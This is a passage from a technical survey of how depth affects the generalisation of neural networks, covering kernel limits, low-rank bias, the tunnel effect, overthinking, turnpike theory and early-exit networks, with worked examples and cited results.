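α = −2 · log(A²)/log(B)

For φ(x) = (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12, A² is 1/2 and B is 2, so α = 2 and the network is consistent for two-dimensional data. For sine and tanh, α suits data on a circle but is too small in higher dimensions, where the classifier behaves more like a majority vote.

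Of the three rules, only the weighted vote with α = d overfits benignly when labels are noisy. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of fresh labels. The nearest-neighbour rule shows tempered overfitting. It errs when either the stored label or the fresh label is wrong, but not both, which happens 18% of the time however large the training set.

Consistency describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite work showing that such classifiers approach the optimum only at a logarithmic rate. If the excess error shrinks like 1/log n, going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it. However, they found that searching over their activation functions at finite depth beat standard classifiers on a range of small benchmark data sets. They left open whether finite networks trained to an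 exact fit can be consistent. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves consistency for ReLU classifiers that minimise a loss function, but gradient descent may not reach that minimum.

### Networks that train but do not generalise

The majority-vote network trains perfectly and fails on new inputs. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) shows that the opposite can also happen. Its main analysis covers networks with tanh-like activation functions. The outcome depends on the size of the random starting weights, which affects the deciding number χ, the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared difference between two nearly identical states.

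| Starting weights | States of two inputs | Training as depth grows | Predictions on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | converge | exponentially slower | keep depending on the data |
| Critical, χ = 1 | converge slowly | stays feasible | shrink towards zero like 1/L |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | drift apart | gets easier | shrink towards zero exponentially |

Training speed depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. In the ordered phase, all the similarities in the matrix approach the same value, so training takes very long to separate the examples. In the chaotic phase, each example ends up similar only to itself, so the network can memorise every label quickly, but a new input resembles nothing in the training set. If each layer cuts the predictions for new inputs to 80% of their size, about 0.1% remains after 30 layers.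 ReLU networks with standard starting weights are critical. Their condition number settles at (n + 3)/3, or about 168 for 500 examples, so they remain trainable at any depth. Their predictions still fade, but slowly.

Xiao and colleagues checked this on finite-width convolutional networks trained with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied the starting weights and the depth over a 20 × 20 grid. Deep chaotic networks reached 100% training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth. The depths at which training or generalisation failed followed the predicted scales.

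Xiao and colleagues' result for the ordered phase seems to conflict with that of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who obtain a majority vote there, but the two groups take the limits in a different order. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add a small ridge penalty, let the depth grow to infinity, and only then remove the penalty. The differences between inputs shrink exponentially with depth, so any fixed penalty eventually outweighs them. Xiao and colleagues fit the labels exactly at each depth, which preserves those differences but requires exponentially long training. A network trained for a limited time is probably closer to the majority vote.

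### Residual connections and larger training sets

Residual networks can avoid the collapse if each block's correction shrinks as the network gets deeper. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, multiply each correction by L^(−γ), where L is the depth and γ is between 0.5 and 1. They prove that the kernel of an ordinary ReLU network loses its ability to generalise as depth goes to infinity, while the kernel of the residual network does not.

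Their formulas also show that extra layers may have little effect. With γ = 1, each block adds a term of order 1/L² to the similarity of two states, so all L blocks add only about 1/L, and the rescaled kernel tends to that of a network with a single block as L grows. The extra layers make the steps finer without lengthening the horizon, so the predictor levels off instead of getting worse. The scaling matters more than the shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues found that adding shortcuts without the scaling left the condition number's behaviour unchanged and made the kernel's entries grow exponentially. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) builds another kernel from shortcuts and reports good regression results at depths where the usual kernel does badly, but leaves the reason to future work.

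St-Arnaud and colleagues keep the ordinary ReLU network and tie its depth to the amount of data. Two inputs remain distinguishable until the depth is well above 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation of their states after the first layer. This threshold is about 10 layers for ρ = 0.99 and 100 for ρ = 0.9999. As a data set grows with its dimension fixed, new inputs fall closer to old ones, so the network can be deeper and still distinguish them, provided that training stops early.

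This threshold allows very little depth in high dimensions. In the paper's example, with about a billion points spread at random over a sphere in 128 dimensions, the closest pairs set the threshold at about 1.4 layers, up to a constant factor. Real images cluster more tightly than random points, and it is unclear how much depth that would allow.

### What carries over to networks that learn features

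Xiao and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that some of this theory applies to finite networks. They showed that the starting weights can make a deep network memorise without generalising, and they used the kernel to predict when this happens. Nichani and colleagues found U-shaped curves in both trained ResNets and exact kernels, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on one training recipe. However, the two sets of curves may have different causes.

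The limiting rules do not describe successful deep networks. A majority vote over the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 would be wrong 90% of the time, far more often than the 1,001-layer ReLU networks of He and colleagues. Those networks use shortcuts and batch normalisation, which the majority-vote theorem does not cover.

The theory also lets the width grow to infinity before the depth, so it assumes networks much wider than they are deep. The 1,202-layer network of He and colleagues had at most 64 channels per layer. St-Arnaud and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, when depth is large relative to width, the kernel's variation across random starting weights exceeds its average size, so no single kernel describes the network.

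The most important difference between the kernel limit and an ordinary network is feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that in the kernel limit, the hidden states for a given input barely change during training. An ordinary network can learn to detect wheels or wings, but it can also learn to discard directions of its input, which is a separate way depth can do harm. With a fixed kernel, depth affects only the similarity measure, which the architecture sets before training.

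The kernel regime also hides much of the benefit of depth. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves that kernels of deep fully connected ReLU networks have essentially the same approximation power as those of two-layer ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that in this regime depth alone does not improve the generalisation of fully connected networks. A theory in which extra layers don't help will tend to underestimate the best depth for networks that do benefit from them.

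St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that the kernel limit rules out feature learning. When they trained ReLU networks with hidden layers of 10,000 and 30,000 units, the last hidden layer as a whole moved by 4.9 and 10.6 respectively, although no single unit moved by more than about 0.1 on average. However, the largest change in a single unit was bigger in the wider network (0.14 against 0.10), contrary to the claim that such changes vanish with width. Even if the layer as a whole moves, the limiting predictions still come from a fixed kernel, so the collapse with depth remains.

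A different scaling of the weights and learning rates, called the maximal update parameterisation, lets infinitely wide networks learn features. The theory for infinite depth is less complete. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) proposes limiting equations for how features evolve in very deep residual networks, where each layer's features and gradients influence one another throughout training.

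*Lecture notes* (2026), on Gaussian processes and feature learning, describes an exact result for linear networks under Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over weights, the prior, and updates it with the data. An infinitely deep linear network whose prior is chosen independently of the data has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior has been tuned to fit the data best. In that setting, infinite depth adapts the network to its data, whereas in the ReLU kernel limit it erases almost all the information in the data.

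## How extra layers discard information that shifted inputs need

Unlike a network in the kernel limit, an ordinary network learns which features of its input to keep. When training penalises large weights, extra layers can increase the penalty for keeping many features, so the network may discard some. A discarded feature can matter for shifted inputs even if it doesn't matter for unseen inputs from the training distribution.

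### The price of a weak direction

The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear network, which multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. The product of these matrices is a single matrix A, so if the layers are wide enough, networks of any depth can compute the same functions, but the size of the weights they need depends on the depth.

Any matrix acts separately on a set of perpendicular directions and stretches each by some factor s, called a singular value. The number of singular values above zero is the rank. To stretch a direction by s over L layers, it is cheapest to share the work equally. Each layer then stretches it by s^(1/L) and contributes s^(2/L) to the sum of squared weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces A is therefore

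L · (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, credits this formula to Dai, Karzand and Srebro. The formula implies that weak directions are penalised more, relative to strong ones, as the network gets deeper.

| Layers L | Cost of a direction of strength 0.1, relative to one of strength 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 95% |

Every layer has to pass a weak direction on, and in a very deep network this adds almost as much to the penalty as passing on a strong one. The penalty is then close to the number of directions passed on, whatever their strength.

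Suppose the true relation has two directions, of strength 1 and 0.1, and the training error for each is the squared difference between the true and learned strengths. The penalty is λ/L times the sum of squared weights, as in Jacot's scaling, where L is the number of layers and λ = 0.1. A 2-layer network shrinks both directions by 0.05, to 0.95 and 0.05. A 100-layer network learns 0.999 for the strong direction and drops the weak one, because keeping it would reduce the error by at most 0.01 but add almost 0.1 to the penalty.

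If the weak direction is noise, dropping it improves predictions. If it carries real information, dropping it raises error only slightly on unseen inputs from the training distribution, where the direction contributes little, but can raise error a lot on shifted inputs that vary mainly along it.

This calculation applies to plain networks. In a residual network, the shortcut passes every direction on without adding to the weight penalty, while a block needs nonzero weights to remove one, so the penalty does not favour a low rank in the same way.

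### Rank in nonlinear networks

Jacot extended the result to fully connected networks with ReLUs and similar nonlinear functions. Rank has no single definition for nonlinear functions, so he used two. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the input can be reduced to k numbers that are enough to compute the output. A function that uses only the height and width of an object in a photograph has a bottleneck rank of at most 2.

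He proved that, as L grows, the smallest sum of squared weights that computes a given function, divided by L, approaches a value between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from a network in which a few layers reduce the input to k numbers, a few more compute the output from them, and all the layers in between copy the k numbers, each adding k to the sum. In a very deep network the copying layers account for most of the sum, so the penalty is lowest for the narrowest possible bottleneck.

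This can go too far, because a function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then follows a winding curve through all the correct answers. Each layer has to carry only one number instead of k, so beyond some depth this function has a smaller weight penalty than the true function. Jacot proves that, at such depths, the weights with the lowest training objective compute a function of approximately rank 1, even if the true rank is higher. All the answers of such a function lie close to one curve, so it is generally wrong on unseen inputs as well as shifted ones.

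More training data makes a rank-1 solution less likely. Its curve must pass through every training answer, so it gets longer as examples are added, and a longer curve needs a steeper function with larger weights. Jacot therefore expects the optimal network to recover the true rank over a range of depths that widens as the training set grows. But the number of examples his argument needs to rule out the rank-1 solution grows exponentially with depth.

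Jacot never saw gradient descent underestimate the true rank, even in very deep networks, and suggests that training settles in one of many local minima instead. In one experiment, he trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, and the middle layers represented the data with about four strong directions. His warning about excessive depth therefore applies to the best possible weights rather than those that training found in his experiments.

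The bias towards low rank helps when the true relation has a low rank, as in matrix completion, which fills in missing entries of a table, such as film ratings, by assuming that a few factors explain them. Underestimating the rank is rarely a problem there, because a linear model with too low a rank cannot fit the known entries. Jacot also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. A deep one trained on handwritten digits could clean up noisy digits without any training on noise, because reducing the input to a few numbers removes variation that is absent from the training data. On a simple two-dimensional data set, a deep autoencoder removed noise but a shallow one did not.

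### The tunnel effect

This kind of compression also appears in trained image classifiers, where researchers measure it with linear probes. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on one layer's output, and test it on new images. The probe's accuracy shows how well a linear rule can distinguish the classes using that output.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, probed every layer of three kinds of network: fully connected networks, VGGs (plain convolutional networks) and ResNets. They trained them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection with ten classes. This is the layer at which a probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy:

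| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Accuracy on unseen images barely changes through the tunnel, but the states become much simpler. The states for images of the same class move closer together, the class centres move apart, and in the fully connected and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 the rank of the states falls to about ten, the number of classes.

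Adding layers mostly lengthened the tunnel. In fully connected networks of different depths, the extractor always ended at about the fourth layer. VGGs trained from scratch with fewer layers were about as accurate as the full network, as long as they were at least as deep as its extractor. The trained network still depends on its tunnel layers, since resetting their weights to their initial values made it much less accurate.

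On shifted data, the results are different. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes, using the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy then fell along with the rank. They plot the fall without giving numbers, but Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) later measured it in VGG networks in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*. Across eight other image collections, a probe on the second-to-last layer reached on average only 36% of the accuracy of a probe on the best layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 73% in those trained on CIFAR-100.

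When Masarczyk and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on other data sets, the tunnel hurt performance least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This suggests that the tunnel keeps the information that separates the training classes and drops the rest.

A probe trained on new classes tests whether the frozen layers still hold what the new task needs. It does not test extrapolation directly, because it learns from examples of the new data. A linear probe can also fail because the information has changed form, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites the argument that weak probes underestimate what a layer contains. The falling rank is separate evidence that some information is lost, but Masarczyk and colleagues counted only directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one, so information in weaker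 directions may survive.

### The same effective depth on unseen inputs

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that surplus layers change the solution little, but they drew a reassuring conclusion about unseen inputs. At each layer, they assign a training image to the class with the nearest centre, which is the class's average state at that layer. A network's effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a small share ε of the training images.

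In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), effective depth hardly changed with actual depth once the network was deep enough. It increased when some labels were wrong. In a 10-layer network trained on MNIST with ε = 1%, giving 2% of the images random labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 10.

Galanti and colleagues turn this into a generalisation bound. If a network trained on one half of the data misclassifies a share p of the other half, it fits a data set made up of the first half, correctly labelled, and the second half with a share p of wrong labels. The argument assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over images and labels, and that fitting more wrong labels takes more depth. If the network's effective depth is smaller than the least depth at which any network of its kind could fit such a data set, its error is therefore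 probably below p.

For networks with 16, 18 and 20 layers trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was 26.6%, 26.5% and 26.5%, and the bound was 66%, 66% and 53%. The bound is loose, but it is below the 90% error of random guessing and does not grow with depth. Over the same depths, the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky rose from about 12 million to 13 billion. On MNIST, the new bound was 10% and the true error was 0.75%.

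Results from such a narrow range of depths can't rule out harm in much deeper networks, such as the ResNets whose test loss rose in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues. Test loss could still rise when effective depth stays constant, because the surplus layers transform the states before they reach the output.

The bound also doesn't cover shifted inputs, so the results of Galanti and colleagues are compatible with the tunnel effect. Surplus layers can leave the error on unseen images unchanged while removing information needed for a different set of images.

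### Deeper and shallower networks compared

Comparing the layers of one network does not show how a shallower network would have performed. Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, including pairs that differ in depth. They measured accuracy on unseen images, then trained probes on eight other collections, including birds, aircraft, flowers and artistic renderings of objects. The table shows four pairs trained on 100 classes from ImageNet. Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens.

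| Networks compared | Image width | Augmentation | Unseen images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 and 17 layers | 32 pixels | no | 52.2% → 52.0% | 36.7% → 22.4% |
| VGG, 11 and 17 layers | 224 pixels | yes | 83.0% → 86.3% | 53.9% → 51.9% |
| ResNet, 18 and 34 layers | 224 pixels | yes | 81.7% → 83.1% | 53.4% → 51.1% |
| Vision transformer, 12 and 18 blocks | 224 pixels | yes | 60.7% → 70.2% | 45.8% → 50.0% |

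In the first pair, six more layers did not change accuracy on unseen images but lowered it by 14 points on shifted ones. Dividing the accuracies by the shares retained gives an average accuracy for the best layer of 45% in the shallower VGG and 44% in the deeper one. The deeper network had learned features about as useful as the shallower one's, but its later layers lost them.

With larger images and augmentation, extra depth improved results on unseen images and worsened them by only about 2 points on shifted ones. Each configuration has only one trained network, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. The deeper vision transformer did better on both measures, though it also trained for 60 passes over the data instead of 40. In every pair the deeper network also has more parameters, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of depth.

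The training data mattered more than depth. A network has less information to discard when it is trained on more classes and more varied images. When Harun and colleagues held the number of training images at 10,000, networks trained on 10 classes retained 30% of their best accuracy on shifted images, and those trained on 100 classes retained 80%. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had little effect. Augmentation raised the share retained from 64% to 78% on average, and removing two early pooling steps, which shrink the image, raised it from 65% to 84%.

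Tunnels are common in small experiments but not universal. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their best accuracy and only 4 retained 95% or more. Of eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet, six retained more than 95%, and the other two were ResNet-50s.

Harun and colleagues also tested a claim that the later layers do not depend on the task. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the tunnel from the first task with the one from the second hardly changed accuracy on the first task (92.0% before, 92.5% after). When Harun and colleagues repeated this on ImageNet with 50 classes per task, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6%. With more classes, the later layers learn something specific to the task, and removing them would do harm.

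### Middle and last layers of large models

Large language models show a similar pattern. *Layer by Layer* (2025), by Skean and colleagues, compared the layers of three models on tasks such as text classification. In nearly every task, a middle layer gave better results than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) cites earlier evidence that middle layers capture factual knowledge better than the last layer.

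Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also tested a fixed depth, using nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. Reading the state 60% of the way through the model, instead of at the end, changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, with an average gain of about half a point. Reading it inside the block at the same depth, just after the second normalisation step, gained 2.4 points on average. The choice of layer therefore explains only a small part of the benefit, and even the 60% figure comes from the results of the same nine models.

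These experiments change the task more than the inputs. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of a language model mostly refine its prediction of the next token, so unsurprisingly they are less useful for classifying a text by its topic. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes related evidence from multilingual models, in which representations of different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then less similar. The last layers may be turning a general meaning back into words of one language, which the model needs to predict the next token.

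Odonnat and colleagues tested shifted inputs more directly in vision models, training probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and testing them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, choosing a better place in the network to probe helped more, and the best layer moved earlier. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) also found that probes on the third-to-last layer consistently did better under shift than probes on the second-to-last, although the best layer varied between data sets.

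Across 18 image data sets and 15 vision models, the benefit was larger for data sets that were harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. For one DINOv2 model, trained without labels, reading the network at the best place gained 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings, but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The gains were also smaller in models trained on more data, though Odonnat and colleagues caution that these models differ in other ways.

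Further training can reverse this loss. When Odonnat and colleagues continued training a vision model on images very different from its original data, accuracy no longer peaked at the middle layers but rose steadily up to the last layer.

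## When later layers spoil an answer that earlier layers had reached

Classifiers like the probes in the previous section, but trained on the network's own classes instead of a new task, can show whether the network has the right label for an image partway through. Often it does, and sometimes the remaining layers change that label to a wrong one.

### Wasteful and destructive overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras named this problem overthinking in *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018). They attach internal classifiers at several depths of an image network, and each predicts the label from the state at that depth. The network overthinks an input if one of these internal predictions is already correct. The rest of the computation is then wasted if the final answer is also correct, and destructive if it is wrong.

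"Shallow-Deep Networks" (Kaya et al., 2019) studies an existing network by attaching classifiers to its intermediate layers and training only those, so the network's own weights and predictions stay the same. Its main case study is a VGG-16 with 59% test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Across four architectures and three image tasks, about half of all misclassified inputs had been classified correctly at an earlier layer. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident classifier cut average compute by more than half and preserved accuracy.

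Later layers also correct mistakes, so the spoiled answers don't show that removing layers could halve the errors. Suppose a network labels 590 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a classifier halfway through labels 500 correctly. If the full network gets 60 of those 500 wrong, the later layers have spoiled 60 answers but repaired 150. The definition also counts any image that the network gets wrong and at least one internal classifier gets right. When several classifiers disagree, one may be right by luck, and nobody can tell which one is right without knowing the label.

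Overthinking concerns how one trained network processes one input, whereas overfitting raises the population risk of the whole network. A network can overthink many images and still be more accurate than every shallower version of itself. Kaya and colleagues point out that regularisers such as dropout reduce overfitting, while overthinking has no general remedy.

### Charging a loss at every layer

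Ordinary training measures the loss only at the last layer, so nothing rewards a network for reaching the answer early. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues propose charging for the training error throughout the horizon of a neural ODE:

∫₀ᵀ E(x(t)) dt + λ · ∫₀ᵀ |u(t)|² dt

The longer the states take to reach a low error, the larger the penalty. Once they reach it, zero weights keep them there without adding to the penalty.

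They prove a result for a close relative of this objective. Each training example i gets a fixed target state x̄ᵢ, which the output map turns into the correct label, and the network pays for its distance from the target at every moment:

E(x(T)) + (1/n) · ∫₀ᵀ (|x₁(t) − x̄₁|² + … + |xₙ(t) − x̄ₙ|²) dt + λ · ∫₀ᵀ |u(t)|² dt

For every sufficiently long horizon, the training error, the distance to the targets and the size of the weights at time t are then all at most

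C · exp(−μt)

where C and μ are positive constants that do not depend on T. With a loss only at the end, the bound on the training error was C/T, so cutting it to a hundredth took a horizon a hundred times as long. Under exponential decay with μ = 1, it takes only 4.6 more units of time.

The one-number network from the section on the weight penalty, which learns the true value 1 from a noisy label y, illustrates the effect on predictions. Under the new objective, with y as the target and λ = 1 as before, the optimal path is x(t) = y · (1 − exp(−t)) for every horizon.

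| Horizon T | Share of the label copied, loss only at the end | Share copied, loss throughout | Squared error against the truth, loss only at the end | Squared error, loss throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

When the loss is applied at every layer, the network copies the noisy label sooner. Beyond a horizon of about 4, extra layers hardly change the prediction, but by then the network has already fitted almost all of the noise. This loss removes most of the dependence on depth but does not protect against overfitting.

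The theorem makes the strong assumption that a single set of weights can steer the states of all training examples simultaneously from any configuration to any other, with the size of the weights proportional to the distance. It does not cover cross-entropy, and Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues warn that C and μ may depend exponentially on the number of examples. For the objective that penalises the training error itself, they have only numerical evidence. In small classification problems with cross-entropy, the error decayed and the states settled, as they had in the case covered by the theorem.

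### The turnpike

Control theorists call this behaviour a turnpike, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey, the quickest route joins the motorway early, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves near the destination. Püttschneider and colleagues illustrate it with a system whose state is a single number:

x(k+1) = 2 · x(k) + u(k)

The state starts at 0, and each step adds a penalty of (x − 2)² + u². Holding the state at x requires u = −x, so the penalty per step is (x − 2)² + x², which is lowest at x = 1. For every horizon from 5 to 40 steps, the optimal path climbs quickly to 1 and stays near it until the end. It then moves away because the last control affects only the final state, which has no penalty. The best last control is therefore zero, which doubles the state.

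A control problem has the turnpike property if, for any tolerance, the number of steps on which the state or the control is outside that tolerance of its steady value stays below a fixed limit, however long the horizon. In a residual network with constant state size, the turnpike is a long run of blocks whose weights are close to zero, so they barely change the states, which stay near their targets.

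Cross-entropy complicates this because it never reaches zero, so the ideal state is infinitely far away. Püttschneider and Faulwasser (2024), in *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets*, solve the problem with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to a value such as 90% instead of 100%. With ten classes and a 90% target, the loss is lowest when the score of the correct class exceeds each of the others by ln 81, or about 4.4, which a network can reach. They prove that a turnpike then exists, and they observe it in networks trained on two interleaved spirals and on MNIST. They suggest using it to find very shallow networks that are deep enough for a task.

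### How many exits can have a high loss

In their 2026 paper, Püttschneider and colleagues keep ordinary cross-entropy and look for a turnpike in the loss instead of the state. Their networks have early exits, which are small classifiers attached after some or all of the residual blocks. Training minimises the sum

γ · (training loss of exit 1 + training loss of exit 2 + …) + training loss of the final output

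where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the exits count. They assume that some infinitely deep network has a training loss of at most β · ρᵏ at the exit after block k, with ρ below 1. Cutting that network off after N blocks gives a network of depth N whose objective is at most

γβ · (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) + β = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β

Suppose that training comes within δ of the lowest possible objective. The trained network's objective is then at most

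J = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β + δ

Each output with a training loss above ε adds more than γε to the objective, so there are at most J/(γε) such outputs, a bound that does not include the depth N.

For example, take β = 2.3, the loss from giving ten classes equal probability, with ρ = 0.8, γ = 1 and δ = 0. Then J is 11.5 + 2.3 = 13.8. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 13.8/0.5 = 27.6, so at most 27 outputs can have a training loss above 0.5, whether the network has 50 blocks or 5,000.

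The limit depends heavily on γ. The same paper's experiments used γ = 0.02 for networks with an exit after every block. With the other numbers unchanged, J is 2.53 and the limit is 253 outputs. The deepest network had only 55 outputs, so in this example the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

The bound also assumes that δ does not change with depth, meaning that training works equally well at every depth. The plain networks in He et al. show that this assumption can be badly wrong, although residual connections make it more plausible.

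Püttschneider and colleagues prove that their assumption about β and ρ holds for fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections. In their construction, a finite number of blocks first moves every training example to a position that encodes its label. Each later block at least doubles the score of the correct class and leaves the others at zero. With ten classes, the loss falls from 1.46 at a score of 1 to 0.80 at 2, 0.15 at 4 and 0.003 at 8.

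This construction works for any labels, including random ones, as long as no two training inputs are identical. The theorem therefore bounds how deep the network must be to fit its training set, but it doesn't establish whether the fit will hold on unseen inputs.

### Falling and rising test loss

The evidence for unseen inputs is experimental. Püttschneider and colleagues trained residual networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with exits after every block or every sixth block. On CIFAR-10, all the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, and training accuracy levelled off within 30 blocks. The curves for networks of different depths were similar, as the theorem predicts.

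Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose and levelled off along the layers, about 7 percentage points below training accuracy. Test loss fell and then rose, and it was not lowest at the final output in any of the networks.

Test loss and test error diverged because the network became more and more confident in its wrong answers, while its loss on correctly classified test images settled near zero. Suppose the network misclassifies 7% of test images, and the probability it gives to their correct class falls from 10% to 0.1% in the later layers. Their contribution to the average loss triples, from 0.16 to 0.48, but the number of errors stays the same. Population risk therefore rises along the layers when measured by cross-entropy, but not when measured by the number of mistakes. The rise matters to users who act on the predicted probabilities, such as a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

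These results give little evidence of how often later layers destroy a correct answer. The published loss curves group images by whether the final prediction was right, and do not track the images that an early exit labelled correctly and the last layer got wrong. Püttschneider and colleagues suggest that growing overconfidence may explain why destructive overthinking occurs mainly at the first exits. Their exits shaped the networks' weights during training, whereas Kaya and colleagues added classifiers to finished networks. Püttschneider and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences between their networks may be due to chance.

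On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, no network fitted its training images perfectly, and the training loss was still falling at the last block. Püttschneider and colleagues conclude that these networks had not fully reached the turnpike and that more depth would probably have helped.

### A stopping time learned from data

A network can also learn how long to run. Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, train a differential equation that removes noise or blur from photographs. The state x starts as the corrupted image and follows

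dx/dt = −Aᵀ(Ax − b) − r(x)

Here b is the corrupted image and A is the known blur, or leaves the image unchanged when the task is to remove noise. The first term keeps the restored image consistent with the corrupted one. The second, r, consists of trained filters and nonlinear functions that suppress patterns unlikely to occur in a clean photograph. Training adjusts r and the horizon T together to minimise the squared distance between x(T) and the clean image.

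At the best T, the distance to the clean photograph stops shrinking, which happens when the image is moving perpendicular to the remaining error. After that, the equation moves the image away from the clean photograph, at least for a while, because it would eventually settle on a different image. The trained filters describe natural images only roughly, so running the equation to the end also removes real detail.

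Effland and colleagues put no upper limit on T in their experiments, but the learned value was always finite. They trained networks with 2 to 50 steps on 200 photographs. As the number of steps grew, the quality of the restored test images rose and then levelled off, and T approached a fixed value, which was about 20 times larger for removing blur than for removing noise. Past a certain number, extra steps only divided the learned horizon more finely and brought negligible gain.

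Effland and colleagues trained one network to remove noise from images and another to remove blur, and found that image quality peaked when each ran for about the time learned in training. When they ran the denoising network for half that time, noise remained, and when they ran it for too long, it smoothed away fine patterns. Running the deblurring network for too long created ringing, false ripples that grew stronger the longer it ran.

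The best stopping time also depends on the input. For the denoising network, Effland and colleagues kept the filters trained at one noise level and relearned only T for the others:

| Noise level | Learned T | Image quality, only T relearned | Image quality, everything relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.76 | 30.00 dB | 30.05 dB |
| 0.125 | 1.51 | 27.73 dB | 27.72 dB |
| 0.15 | 2.06 | 26.95 dB | 26.95 dB |

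Image quality is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. Noisier images needed a longer run, and changing only the run length T worked about as well as retraining the whole network. This worked less well for removing blur. At the strongest blur, relearning only T gave a result 0.4 dB worse than full retraining. A network with a fixed T would stop too early on images noisier than its training data and too late on cleaner ones.

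This network uses the same weights at every step, so it cannot switch off its last steps the way an ordinary residual network can. The choice of horizon therefore matters more here than in a network whose blocks have separate weights.

### Early exits and confidence thresholds

Early exits let a network use a different depth for each input. At each exit, the network computes the uncertainty of its prediction and stops if it is below a threshold. Common measures of uncertainty include 1 minus the highest class probability and the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the first measure is 0.03 and the entropy is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.05 on the first measure, the network would stop there, but if the highest probability were 60%, it would continue to the next exit.

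Püttschneider and colleagues prove that some threshold makes every early exit correct on the training data, with a limit on the exit depth that does not grow with the network. The proof is too weak to be of practical use. It only has a bound on the average training loss, and a single example could account for all of that loss. To be safe, it must require a highest probability of at least

1 − ½ · exp(−nJ/γ)

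where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and the values J = 13.8 and γ = 1 from above, the network could stop only at a probability with about 300,000 nines after the decimal point. Practical thresholds are far looser and carry no guarantee of correctness even on the training images.

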